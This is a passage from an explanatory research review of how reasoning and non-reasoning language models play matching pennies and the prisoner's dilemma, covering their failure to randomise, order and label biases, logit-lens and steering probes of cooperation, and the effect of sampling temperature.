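Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). All six reasoned before answering, and the open-weight models also answered without reasoning, using the same weights. The prompts did not mention equilibrium.

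Each prompt has 12 versions, which balance the letters and the listing order. Foster pooled the replies across these versions and the three base prizes, which gives 1,440 replies per open-weight model and 360 per commercial model for each role and value of k. The table shows the percentages with reasoning.

| Player | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
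| People | – | 96 | – | 16 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At k = 8, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. The total variation distance from people is at most 0.04, so the models' nearly constant answer closely matches human play. People in the Column role varied more, and the models' distances from them range from about 0.01 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 to 0.31 for Nemotron. However, only four of the 25 human Column players chose Left, so that share has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

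The resemblance disappears at k = 2. People split almost evenly, but each model in the Row role, when it used reasoning, nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. For any single prompt, each model's distance from people was about 0.5.

Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to equilibrium in the Column role at k = 8, but probably by accident. In equilibrium, Column's share of Left halves between k = 4 and k = 8, but Gemma 4's share fell by only 1.5 points and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 2.7.

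To see what reasoning changed, we need to compare replies to the same version of a prompt. Foster calculated how often two such replies chose the same action. This agreement rate is 50 percent when replies split evenly between two actions and 100 percent when they all choose the same one. The table shows the rate at k = 8.

| Model | Row, immediate | Row, reasoning | Column, immediate | Column, reasoning |
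|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 60 | 99 | 55 | 97 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 54 | 94 | 55 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 | 98 | 99 | 84 | 75 |

Reasoning made Qwen3.8 and Nemotron far more predictable in both roles. As Row, Gemma 4 already chose the same action almost every time without reasoning. As Column, it became less predictable with reasoning, so its reasoning must not always have led to the same action.

### From an equilibrium mix to one action

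Foster read 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8, all at the $100 base prize. The sample included 16 replies from Gemma 4, 12 from Qwen3.8 and 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the Column role. All 48 worked on the equilibrium mix, and 45 got it right. All 48 then gave reasons for choosing one action. One Gemma 4 reply noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

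The required format probably contributes to this. A reply has to end with one letter, so a model that has calculated a mix of 12.5 and 87.5 percent cannot give that mix as its answer. To carry out the mix, it would need a source of randomness in its own text. Instead, the replies gave a reason to prefer one action, and the same reasons decided the choice nearly every time.

As Row, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often calculated that Top pays more whenever the chance of Left is above 1/k. At k = 8, that threshold is 12.5 percent, and many replies put the chance of Left higher. Qwen3.8 chose Top in all six of its sampled Row replies. In five of them, it assumed that Column would choose each action half the time. Top then earns (k + 1)u/2 on average, which is 4.5u at k = 8, compared with 1.5u from Bottom. The same five replies also cited Top's smaller maximum regret, meaning the most a player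 could miss by choosing it. The sixth relied on regret and on Top's larger maximum prize.

The Column replies show that a model's choices can vary when it reasons in more than one way. Foster deliberately sampled equal numbers of Left and Right replies from Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In its five Right replies, Gemma 4 predicted that Row would go for the large prize, which makes Right the better response. In its five Left replies, it predicted that Row would respond optimally to whatever Column chose, so Column would earn $100 either way. It then chose Left for the higher total earnings, since Left can give the two players 9u at k = 8, while Right always gives them 3u. This second argument is odd because neither player sees the other's choice, but it leads to a different action. If Gemma 4 uses one of these two arguments in nearly all its Column replies, it uses the second in about 15 percent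 of them, which is its share of Left replies.

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the same thing when it plays Row at k = 4, where it chose Top in only 64 percent of replies. Eight of its ten sampled Row replies chose Top on the grounds that Column was likely enough to play Left. The other two took the reasoning a step further and chose Bottom, on the grounds that Column would anticipate Row's attraction to the large prize and play Right.

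As Foster points out, most of Gemini's choices fit level-k reasoning. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random and plays Top, while a level-2 Column player expects Top and plays Right. Each choice makes sense given what that player expects, but Top is not Row's best reply to Right, since Row would earn 2u from Bottom and only u from Top. Two copies of the model would usually end up at Top and Right, and the copy playing Row would have done better by reasoning one step further.

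Gemini's reasoning may also draw on memory of Goeree and Holt's experiment. At the $100 base prize, 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8 named Goeree or Holt, whereas the other models almost never did. Its choice of Top at k = 8 is therefore weaker evidence of human-like thinking than the other models' choices.

For the commercial models, Foster could read only the providers' summaries of the reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna's summaries rarely mentioned mixed strategies. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that determined the answer. These limitations do not affect the data on which actions the models chose.

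Reasoning can also replace one constant answer with another. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of a model play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when asked only for an action, but almost always defected when it reasoned step by step. The prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium, although they report that removing this statement did not change the results. Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B also moved towards defection, but less consistently.

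### When the prompt gives the probabilities

A model might choose one action in the game for strategic reasons rather than because it can't randomize. Foster therefore added a task with no opponent and no prizes, in which the model must choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100, again with 12 versions of each prompt.

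The table covers the eight unequal values of π. It shows how often the reasoning models chose the less likely letter and how often they should have.

| Model | Less likely letter | Expected | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 666 | 3,840 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 | 666 | 3,840 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 46 | 666 | 3,840 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 166 | 960 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 166 | 960 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 166 | 960 |

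The models nearly always chose the most likely outcome instead of producing the requested mix. A program that always chose the most likely outcome, and split evenly at π = ½, would miss the nine targets by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The six models missed by between 15.5 and 18.7 points. The extra error came mostly from the π = ½ target, where every model except Gemini clearly favoured the letter named in the instruction. Nemotron chose that letter 90 percent of the time.

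Reasoning made two of the open-weight models more extreme. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 answers, but this was largely because it favoured the named letter at every probability. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points with reasoning. Gemma 4 is an exception because it always chose the likelier letter, with or without reasoning.

The models often wrote about randomness without producing it. Nearly all of Gemma 4's and Nemotron's replies mentioned a random draw or a device such as a coin or a die. Foster's keyword search found an imagined result, such as a number the model said it had drawn, in 65 percent of Gemma 4's replies and 82 percent of Nemotron's. Many replies from Nemotron, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 said the model could not generate a random outcome.

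A model could in principle make a random choice by imagining a random draw in its reasoning, because it samples every token at random. But the numbers it draws would have to be evenly spread across repeated runs, and models write some numbers more often than others. Jang and colleagues tested this method by telling GPT-4o to write down a number u between 0 and 1 and use it to select an option. For a 70:30 choice between A and B, the model should choose A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise.

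In GPT-4o's 200 replies, u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. Its standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.29 for a uniform draw. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly and chose A every time. In the notation above, every u it was likely to write belonged to a line that ended in A.

GPT-4o's answer also matched the number it had written down in at least 97 percent of replies for a fair coin and for one of the five-option targets. For the other two targets, the answer matched in only 38 and 20 percent of replies.

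### Switching the reasoning off

Reasoning alone does not explain the concentration. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemini and Qwen3 models by having them give random numbers immediately, without reasoning first, and they still failed to sample evenly. Qwen3-8B got worse without reasoning and answered only 42.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learned to write out their reasoning during post-training. Suppressing the reasoning did not restore the variety of their final answers at any stage of training. Answering without reasoning was unusual for these models, since they had not learned to do it, but both results still suggest that much of the concentration is already in the weights.

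Reasoning can bring answers closer to a requested distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests how well a model's repeated answers follow a distribution described in the prompt. Reasoning raised the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B by about five points on the easier tests, but it did not help Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which kept repeating one number. According to the paper, reasoning helps because a model first has to understand which distribution the prompt describes. That would also explain the difference from Foster's task, which gives the probabilities directly, so the model has little to work out.

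### When models can see their earlier choices

A person who wants to mix evenly might look back at earlier choices. Foster let the models do the same in the task with stated probabilities by having each make ten decisions in a row and giving it a list of its previous answers.

At π = ½, this brought the named letter's share to between 49 and 55 percent for five of the six models. They achieved this mostly by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent fair draws would switch half the time. Nemotron, the sixth model, switched in 41 percent and still chose the named letter 65 percent of the time.

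The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads about 25 percent of the time (252/1,024), so about 12 of 48 random sequences would have an even split.

At π = ⅓, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 usually chose the named letter a fixed number of times per sequence. Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41 of 48. Independent draws would give about 12 such sequences per model. When the probabilities were unequal, the other four models mostly chose the likelier letter. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, chose the less likely letter in only 5 of 960 decisions.

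A model can fill a quota only if it has made earlier decisions, and in a one-shot game it has made none. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 almost never chose the less likely letter in the first decision of a sequence, when they also had no earlier decisions.

Choices can also be predictable when their overall frequencies are correct. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the same three models came very close to the equilibrium frequencies in repeated matching pennies by alternating between the two actions. The prompt had named the 50:50 mix. In some runs where the models always chose the most likely token, both players used each action exactly half the time, but one player won every round.

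### Is one action a sensible answer?

A model's answer to a single question has to be one action. If the model and the other player will never meet again, it may not matter whether the model chose that action at random or would choose it every time.

This defence is correct when the opponent already plays the equilibrium mix. Suppose Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Row then earns

- k(1/k)u + (1 − 1/k)u = (2 − 1/k)u from Top
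- (1/k)u + (1 − 1/k)2u = (2 − 1/k)u from Bottom

At k = 8 and u = $100, Top and Bottom each earn Row $187.50 on average, so always choosing Top, always choosing Bottom and tossing a coin all earn the same. Similarly, Column earns 1.5u from either action if Row plays Top half the time.

A single action can even earn more than the mix when the opponent is not in equilibrium. Against the people in Goeree and Holt's game, who chose Left 16 percent of the time, Top would have earned an average of 2.12u and Bottom 1.84u. Against Row players who chose Top 96 percent of the time, Right would have earned 1.96u and Left only 1.04u. Right's advantage is large, but Top would have earned slightly less than Bottom if one of the four people who chose Left had chosen Right.

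The defence fails when an opponent can learn the model's habit. An opponent who knows that Row always plays Top will play Right and earn 2u instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5u. Row then gets u, which at k = 8 is 47 percent less than the 1.875u it would earn in equilibrium.

An opponent can predict a model's choice from the choices of other copies, since they behave in the same way. If a model chooses one of two actions 97 percent of the time, an opponent who sees one copy's choice and expects the next copy to repeat it will be right with probability 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94 percent. A game that is one-shot for the model may therefore be a repeated game for someone who plays many copies of it.

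To estimate how much such an opponent could gain, Foster randomly split the model's replies to each prompt in half, used one half to find the opponent's best action, and tested that action on the other half. The table shows the gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

| Model | Opponent's gain (%) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
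| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 | 20.2 to 22.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 17.9 to 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 | 21.3 to 26.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | 20.1 to 31.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 56.2 | 53.4 to 59.0 |

Nemotron's loss is probably so large because it often plays Left as Column when the prompt lists Left first. At k = 8, an opponent who expects this can play Top and collect 8u instead of 1.875u.

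These gains are for an opponent who knows the exact prompt and has a sample of replies to it. An opponent who had seen only other wordings might do worse, especially if the order of the options affects the model's choice. The program in West and Potts's rock-paper-scissors experiment had a greater advantage because it could read the model's probabilities directly.

People who face opponents like this learn to mix better. Foster cites studies of professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties. These athletes play such games repeatedly for high stakes, and they come closer to the equilibrium mix than people in laboratory experiments do.

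The defence also does not apply to the task with stated probabilities. The game prompt did not require a random choice, so a model that always picks Top has not disobeyed it. The other task's instructions were to choose a letter with a given probability, such as 25 percent. A single reply cannot show that a model failed to do this, but Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the 25 percent option in their reasoned replies.

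## Action names, labels and the order of options

Every prompt has to name the actions and list them in some order. The names and order don't affect the payoffs, but either can change a model's most common answer. Averaging results over several versions of a prompt can hide these changes.

### A 50:50 split without any mixing

The clearest example is Foster's matching pennies game, in which the multiplier k sets Row's prize for Top and Left. At k = 2, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row when reasoning.

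| First-listed action | Replies | Chose Top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 720 | 100 |
| Bottom | 720 | 0 |

Gemma 4 was not randomizing, even though its pooled share of Top is 50 percent, the same as in equilibrium. It never gave two different answers to the same prompt. The other models behaved almost the same way. Nemotron 3.5 chose the first-listed action in 1,438 replies and Qwen3.8 in 1,432, while the three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

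The pooled share of Top at k = 2 has to be 50 percent. The actions appear in the prompts only as letters, and "Top" and "Bottom" are Foster's names for them in the analysis. At k = 2, Row earns 2u from either match and u from either mismatch, so exchanging Top with Bottom and Left with Right leaves the game unchanged. A prompt in which J means Top and comes first is therefore identical to one in which J means Bottom and comes first. If the model chooses J with probability p, the share of Top is p in one version and 1 − p in the other, so the average is ½ for any p.

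This symmetry is absent at k = 4, but Gemma 4's immediate answers, when pooled, still looked misleadingly like equilibrium play. With a base prize of $100, the model chose Top in all 240 replies when Top was listed first and in none of the 240 when Top was listed second. The pooled share of Top was again exactly 50 percent, which is the equilibrium share for Row.

The variance formula for lines of reasoning also applies to prompt versions. For Gemma 4 at k = 2, all the variance comes from differences between versions, whereas a player who tosses a coin every time varies only within each version.

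At k = 2, Gemini 3.8 Flash's choices mostly followed the listing order when it played Row but varied like coin tosses when it played Column. Its pooled shares were similar in the two roles, at 49 percent Top as Row and 51 percent Left as Column. But two of its replies to the same prompt version agreed 94 percent of the time as Row and only 50 percent of the time as Column.

Researchers should therefore report the results for each prompt version before pooling them. If they need a single number, they can calculate the modal share for each version and average those shares. For Gemma 4 at k = 2, this average is 100 percent, whereas the modal share of the pooled answers is 50 percent.

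*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* draws one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial and shuffles the order of the two options in every round. Shuffling prevents a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference for cooperation, but a model that always chose the first option would still appear to cooperate about half the time.

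### Letters and positions

If a prompt always lists A before B, nobody can tell whether a model favours the first position or the letter A. Foster varied both the letters and their order. The table covers all the matching pennies games, and each figure would be 50 if letters and order had no effect.

| Model | Mode | First-listed action (%) | J rather than F (%) | W rather than Z (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
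| Qwen3.8 | immediate | 58.7 | 35.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | reasoning | 60.9 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 | immediate | 78.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 | reasoning | 65.7 | 50.1 | 48.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | immediate | 49.9 | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | reasoning | 81.9 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose Z almost three times as often as W, although the first two columns show no apparent bias. When it reasoned, its preference for Z nearly disappeared, but it strongly preferred the first-listed action, even though an action's label and position are both irrelevant to the choice.

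Letters and positions can also interact. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row at k = 8, with a base prize of $100, it usually chose Top even when Top came second. But when Top was labelled F and the other action, J, came first, Top's share fell to 17.5 percent. As Column in the same game, with Left listed first, it chose Left in 2.5 percent of replies when Left was labelled F and 97.5 percent when it was labelled Q. Left's pooled share across the 12 versions was 39.8 percent, but only one version had a share close to that.

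Even the amount of money affected Gemma 4's choices as a label would. Its share of Left in this game was 20.8 percent with a base prize of $10, 39.8 percent with $100 and 24.8 percent with $1,000. The equilibrium is the same for all three amounts, and the shares do not rise or fall steadily with the stakes.

Experiments that separate labels from positions have found different causes of bias. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played repeated games with actions called A and B. The models still gave A extra probability after the researchers reversed the order, so the bias was towards the letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds a bias towards position in questions with long lists of options. When the researchers numbered the options in reverse, the models still favoured the early positions, which now had the larger numbers.

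Order effects can also be small. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers associated with different cultural regions. It measured the association between position and choice with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and found values between 0.05 and 0.09, which it classes as negligible. But when models chose the Confucian Asia answer, it was listed first 15.6 percent of the time, compared with an expected 10 percent. The analysis also pools all 17 models, so opposite biases could partly cancel out.

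*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people choosing from randomly ordered lists favoured early positions more than the models did, so an order effect alone is not a sign of unhuman behaviour. Gemma 4 differs from a crowd in that the order determined every one of its answers at k = 2.

### When order decides the choice

At k = 4 and k = 8, Top became the more attractive action for Row, and the order of the options almost stopped affecting Gemma 4's choices when it reasoned. It chose Top in all 40 replies to each of 65 of the 72 prompt versions. This suggests that order matters mainly when the choice is close.

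Buchanan and Foster tested this idea with investment portfolios instead of games. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its risk, asked for an immediate choice between two, and then swapped their positions. Let c be the first portfolio's advantage in logits because of its content, and a the advantage of being first. The gap between the first and second options is

- a + c in the original order
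- a − c after the swap

Suppose a is 1 and c is 3. The gaps are 4 and −2, so the model is more likely to choose the same portfolio in either order, with odds of about 55 to 1 when that portfolio is listed first and about 7 to 1 when it is listed second. If c is only 0.5, the gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, and the model is more likely to choose whichever portfolio is listed first. The position effect always changes the strength of the preference, but it reverses the choice only when a is larger than c.

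The results fit this account. The table pools seven open-weight models, with 1,260 pairs of portfolios in each row. A choice counts as decided by position if the model favoured the same position in both orders.

| Type of pair | Average size of c (logits) | Decided by position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 6.1 | 0 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 4.2 | 14 |
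| The two are about equally good for that model | 1.8 | 42 |

The position effect also depends on the options being compared. For Qwen3-14B, it averaged 1.38 logits in ordinary pairs, or odds of about 4 to 1. When the two portfolios were identical, the less favoured label received an average of only 0.05 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent it would receive if the effect were constant. For Llama 3.1 8B, the less favoured label received 42 percent, close to an even split.

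Small changes in wording also altered the effect. Ministral 3 8B gave the less favoured of two identical portfolios 4 percent of the probability with the main prompt and 36 percent when the same information appeared in a compact table. Asking for reasoning did not remove the position effect. In a test of four models, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's average position effect from 0.17 to 2.63 logits and changed Qwen3-8B's from 0.30 logits in favour of the first option to 1.14 against it.

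Option order also affects close comparisons outside economics. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24 to 53 percent of pairs.

### Adding an option that nobody should choose

The choice between two options can also depend on which others are listed. Under the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that people break this rule too. In a well-known example, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule implies that the commuter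 will take each of the three a third of the time, but the commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the rest between the buses. People's odds can also change when the new option is a decoy, meaning one that is plainly worse than another option.

Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. If D is the resulting change in the log odds between the original two, their index is

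I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The score is 1 if the odds stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 1.2. GPT-4o scored 0.30, a factor of about 5.6, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a factor of about 15.

Changing the odds by a factor of 15 has little effect on how often a model picks an option it strongly prefers. Odds of 10,000 to 1 fall to about 650 to 1 at worst, so the model still picks the same option nearly every time. But the same factor turns an even split into 94 to 6. The models' rankings were much more stable than the strength of their preferences. When one portfolio was better than another in both respects, all the models favoured it. Circular preferences among three portfolios were rare, though most of the models had some.

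The low scores partly reflect how strong a model's preferences are. Gemma 4's logits responded almost 40 times as strongly to differences in value as Llama 3.1 8B's, so its preferences could be disturbed more. Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to express the same attitude to risk with different strengths. The index was 0.95 for the weakest setting, 0.86 when the strength doubled and 0.50 when it doubled again. A high score may therefore reflect weak preferences rather than careful choice.

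### The word "Cooperate"

Letters such as J and F have no obvious meaning in a game, but many prompts name the actions in ordinary words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos called the actions Cooperate and Defect in their prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player got 0. When asked for an immediate answer, Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round, but Llama 3 8B defected in almost every round.

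They then changed the prompt one feature at a time. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, as a percentage of rounds.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name for the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
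| Actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Only changes in wording stopped the three larger models from cooperating almost every time. Llama 3 8B responded instead to the game's name. It defected when the prompt called the game a prisoner's dilemma but often cooperated in an unnamed game with the same payoffs, which suggests that it recognised the famous game instead of comparing the payoffs.

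Neutral labels did not reliably produce mixed play. When Qwen 2.5 72B always chose its most likely token, it cooperated in every round even when the actions were labeled Circle and Square. But in six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in only 0 to 39 percent of rounds at the normal sampling setting. Neutral labels also did not show the models to be skilled players. Across 48 random games of various types, Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent and Llama 3 70B in none.

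#### Reading the layers

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a technique called the logit lens to see where in the model cooperation arises. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers, and converts these numbers into logits after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to show which answer would score highest at that point. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only the probabilities of the two action words.

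Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Defect was the more likely answer up to layer 23. Cooperate then rose to a probability of 0.952 at layer 30, and the last layer cut it to 0.393. In logits, the last layer changed Cooperate's lead of 3.0 to a deficit of 0.4. In Llama 3 70B, Cooperate had a similar late rise, to 0.970, but the last layers reduced it only to 0.821. In Qwen 2.5 72B, it also reached 0.970 and ended at 0.589.

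The late rise in Llama 3 8B disappeared when the actions were named Circle and Square. In other games with these labels, the curves had one of two shapes, depending on which label came first in the prompt. The games' payoffs did not explain the difference.

The paper says that the final probabilities of cooperating rank the models in the same order as how often they cooperate when they reason step by step. But in its results, Llama 3 70B had the highest final probability and almost always defected when it reasoned. The final probabilities fit the immediate answers better, since the only model below 0.5 was also the only one that defected, but this comparison includes only three models.

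The base version of Llama 3 8B also had the late rise, and Cooperate stayed the top answer to the end. The association between these prompts and the word "Cooperate" therefore seems to come from pretraining. Post-training weakened this favourite answer, unlike in the random-number tests. The comparison used an earlier set of prompts that the researchers later replaced for their main results.

#### Changing the answer from inside

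To test whether a pattern in the layers affects the decision or only accompanies it, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos averaged the internal numbers of Llama 3 8B over two contrasting sets of prompts and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then added this direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, at three layers. At a strength of −5, the probability of Cooperate fell from 0.393 to 0.005. It rose to 0.821 at +10 and 0.974 at +15, but the model's text was already deteriorating at +10.

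A narrower intervention, which fixed only the component along this direction at one layer and at the last token of the prompt, left the text fluent. Raising the fixed value from −30 to 30 steadily increased the probability of Cooperate from 0.000 to 0.925.

This is good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses it to cooperate. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got an almost unrelated direction, and fixing the component along that one had little effect. They ran these experiments only on Llama 3 8B, the model that normally defects, so they did not show what makes the larger models cooperate.

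The behavioural results are also limited because the games lasted 50 rounds and each prompt after the first included the history, so 50 cooperative moves are not 50 independent one-shot answers. The prompt also included an instruction to act as a rational agent and maximise its own payoff, which a baseline prompt would leave out. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same words.

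The internal tests used different prompts again, with no chat format, an instruction to reason step by step, and an invented history. In the main set, both players had defected in every earlier round. The larger models' constant cooperation appeared in chats where they had to answer immediately. The internal results may help explain that cooperation, but they do not measure the same decision.

### Is the usual answer a preference?

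*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model can have preferences and still show order effects. A model that values two options equally may express its indifference by always choosing A. As evidence, the paper reports that a model's choices fit a consistent set of values much better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. It also finds that order effects are rarer in larger models.

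The better fit doesn't establish that the models were indifferent, because averaging over both orders would also remove a simple position bias unrelated to indifference. Foster's results support indifference more directly. At k = 2, with a base prize of $100, 98.5 percent of Qwen3.8's Row replies and 96.5 percent of Nemotron's contained a form of the word "arbitrary". For Gemma 4, the figure was 41 percent at k = 2 and about 1 percent at k = 8, where Top had become more attractive.

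However, a model can be wrong to treat two actions as equally good. As Column, Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies, and it often called the choice arbitrary, even at k = 8. The two actions are equally good only if Row plays the equilibrium mix. At k = 8, nearly all the people and models in the Row role chose Top, so Right was the better reply.

Indifference also cannot explain the effect of the word "Cooperate", because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models might value cooperation itself, as many people do. They would then be responding to the action as the prompt describes it, and we could not infer what they would choose if the actions had the same payoffs but different names.

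A baseline is good evidence that a model prefers one outcome to another only if the same action remains the most common choice under different names and in every order. Gemma 4's choice of Top at k = 8, when it reasoned, met this standard for the letters and orders that Foster tried. Its choice at k = 2 broke a tie, and Llama 3 70B's cooperation depended on a word. With only one version of the prompt, all three would have looked the same, each with a modal share close to 100 percent.

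## What sampling temperature changes

Sampling temperature is the number that divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Raising it makes a model's one-token answers to a fixed prompt more varied, but the effect is tiny when the logits are far apart. The extra variety also may not resemble the variety in people's answers.

### The formula

At temperature T, a model with logits zᵢ chooses token i with probability

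P_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Since exp(zᵢ/T) is exp(zᵢ) to the power 1/T, we can get the same result from the probabilities at temperature 1, written pᵢ. We raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale so that they add up to 1:

P_T(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model chooses between two actions with probabilities of 98 and 2 percent, or odds of 49 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, so the first action's probability rises to 99.96 percent. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original odds, giving 7 to 1, and the probability falls to 87.5 percent. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so software takes the most likely token every time instead. A study at temperature 0 will therefore find almost no variety in the answers to a single prompt.

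Jang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2. At T = 2, a model will give a 70:30 split only if its split at temperature 1 is about 84:16. Many splits are far more uneven. A gap of 14 between two logits means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. At T = 2 the gap shrinks to 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1, and the leading answer still gets 99.9 percent of the probability. To reach 70:30, the original gap of 14 divided by T has to equal ln(7/3), or 0.85, so T would have to be about 16.5.

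Gaps of this size occur. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw one answer from a stated distribution, then recorded the probabilities of its possible answers. The table's last column gives the temperature at which the probabilities of GPT-4o's two most likely answers would have the same ratio as the two largest probabilities in the stated distribution.

| Target shares (%) | Gap between the two leading answers | Leader's share of those two at T = 2 (%) | Temperature needed |
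|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 14.75 | 99.9 | 17.4 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3.75 | 86.7 | 7.3 |
| 50, 50 | 9.21 | 99.0 | none |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | over 16 | over 99.9 | over 55 |

No finite temperature gives an even split, because dividing two unequal logits by the same number leaves them unequal. The temperature needed also differs from row to row, so no single setting would work for all these requests. Stating the proportions even widened the gap between the logits, from 6.5 to 14.75 for the 70:30 choice.

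### Towards equal shares

Raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change their order, so the most likely token at one temperature is the most likely at every other. If p₁ is its probability at temperature 1, its share at temperature T is

P_T(1) = 1 / Σⱼ (pⱼ/p₁)^(1/T)

As T rises, every ratio below 1 moves closer to 1, so the sum of the ratios grows and the most likely token's share falls. As T grows without limit, every ratio approaches 1 and each of the N tokens approaches a share of 1/N. The calculation uses no data on human choices.

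The table applies this to the model from the first worked example, which chose actions A, B and C with shares of 80, 15 and 5 percent. One crowd has shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and the other has shares of 5, 15 and 80 percent.

| Temperature | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Distance from the first crowd | Distance from the crowd that prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
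| 1 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 59.4 | 25.7 | 14.9 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The model's distribution gets very close to the first crowd's at T = 5 and overshoots it at higher temperatures. It never gets within 0.47 of the second crowd's because A remains the model's most probable answer. If 95 percent of a crowd chose A, any increase in temperature above 1 would move the model's distribution further from that crowd's.

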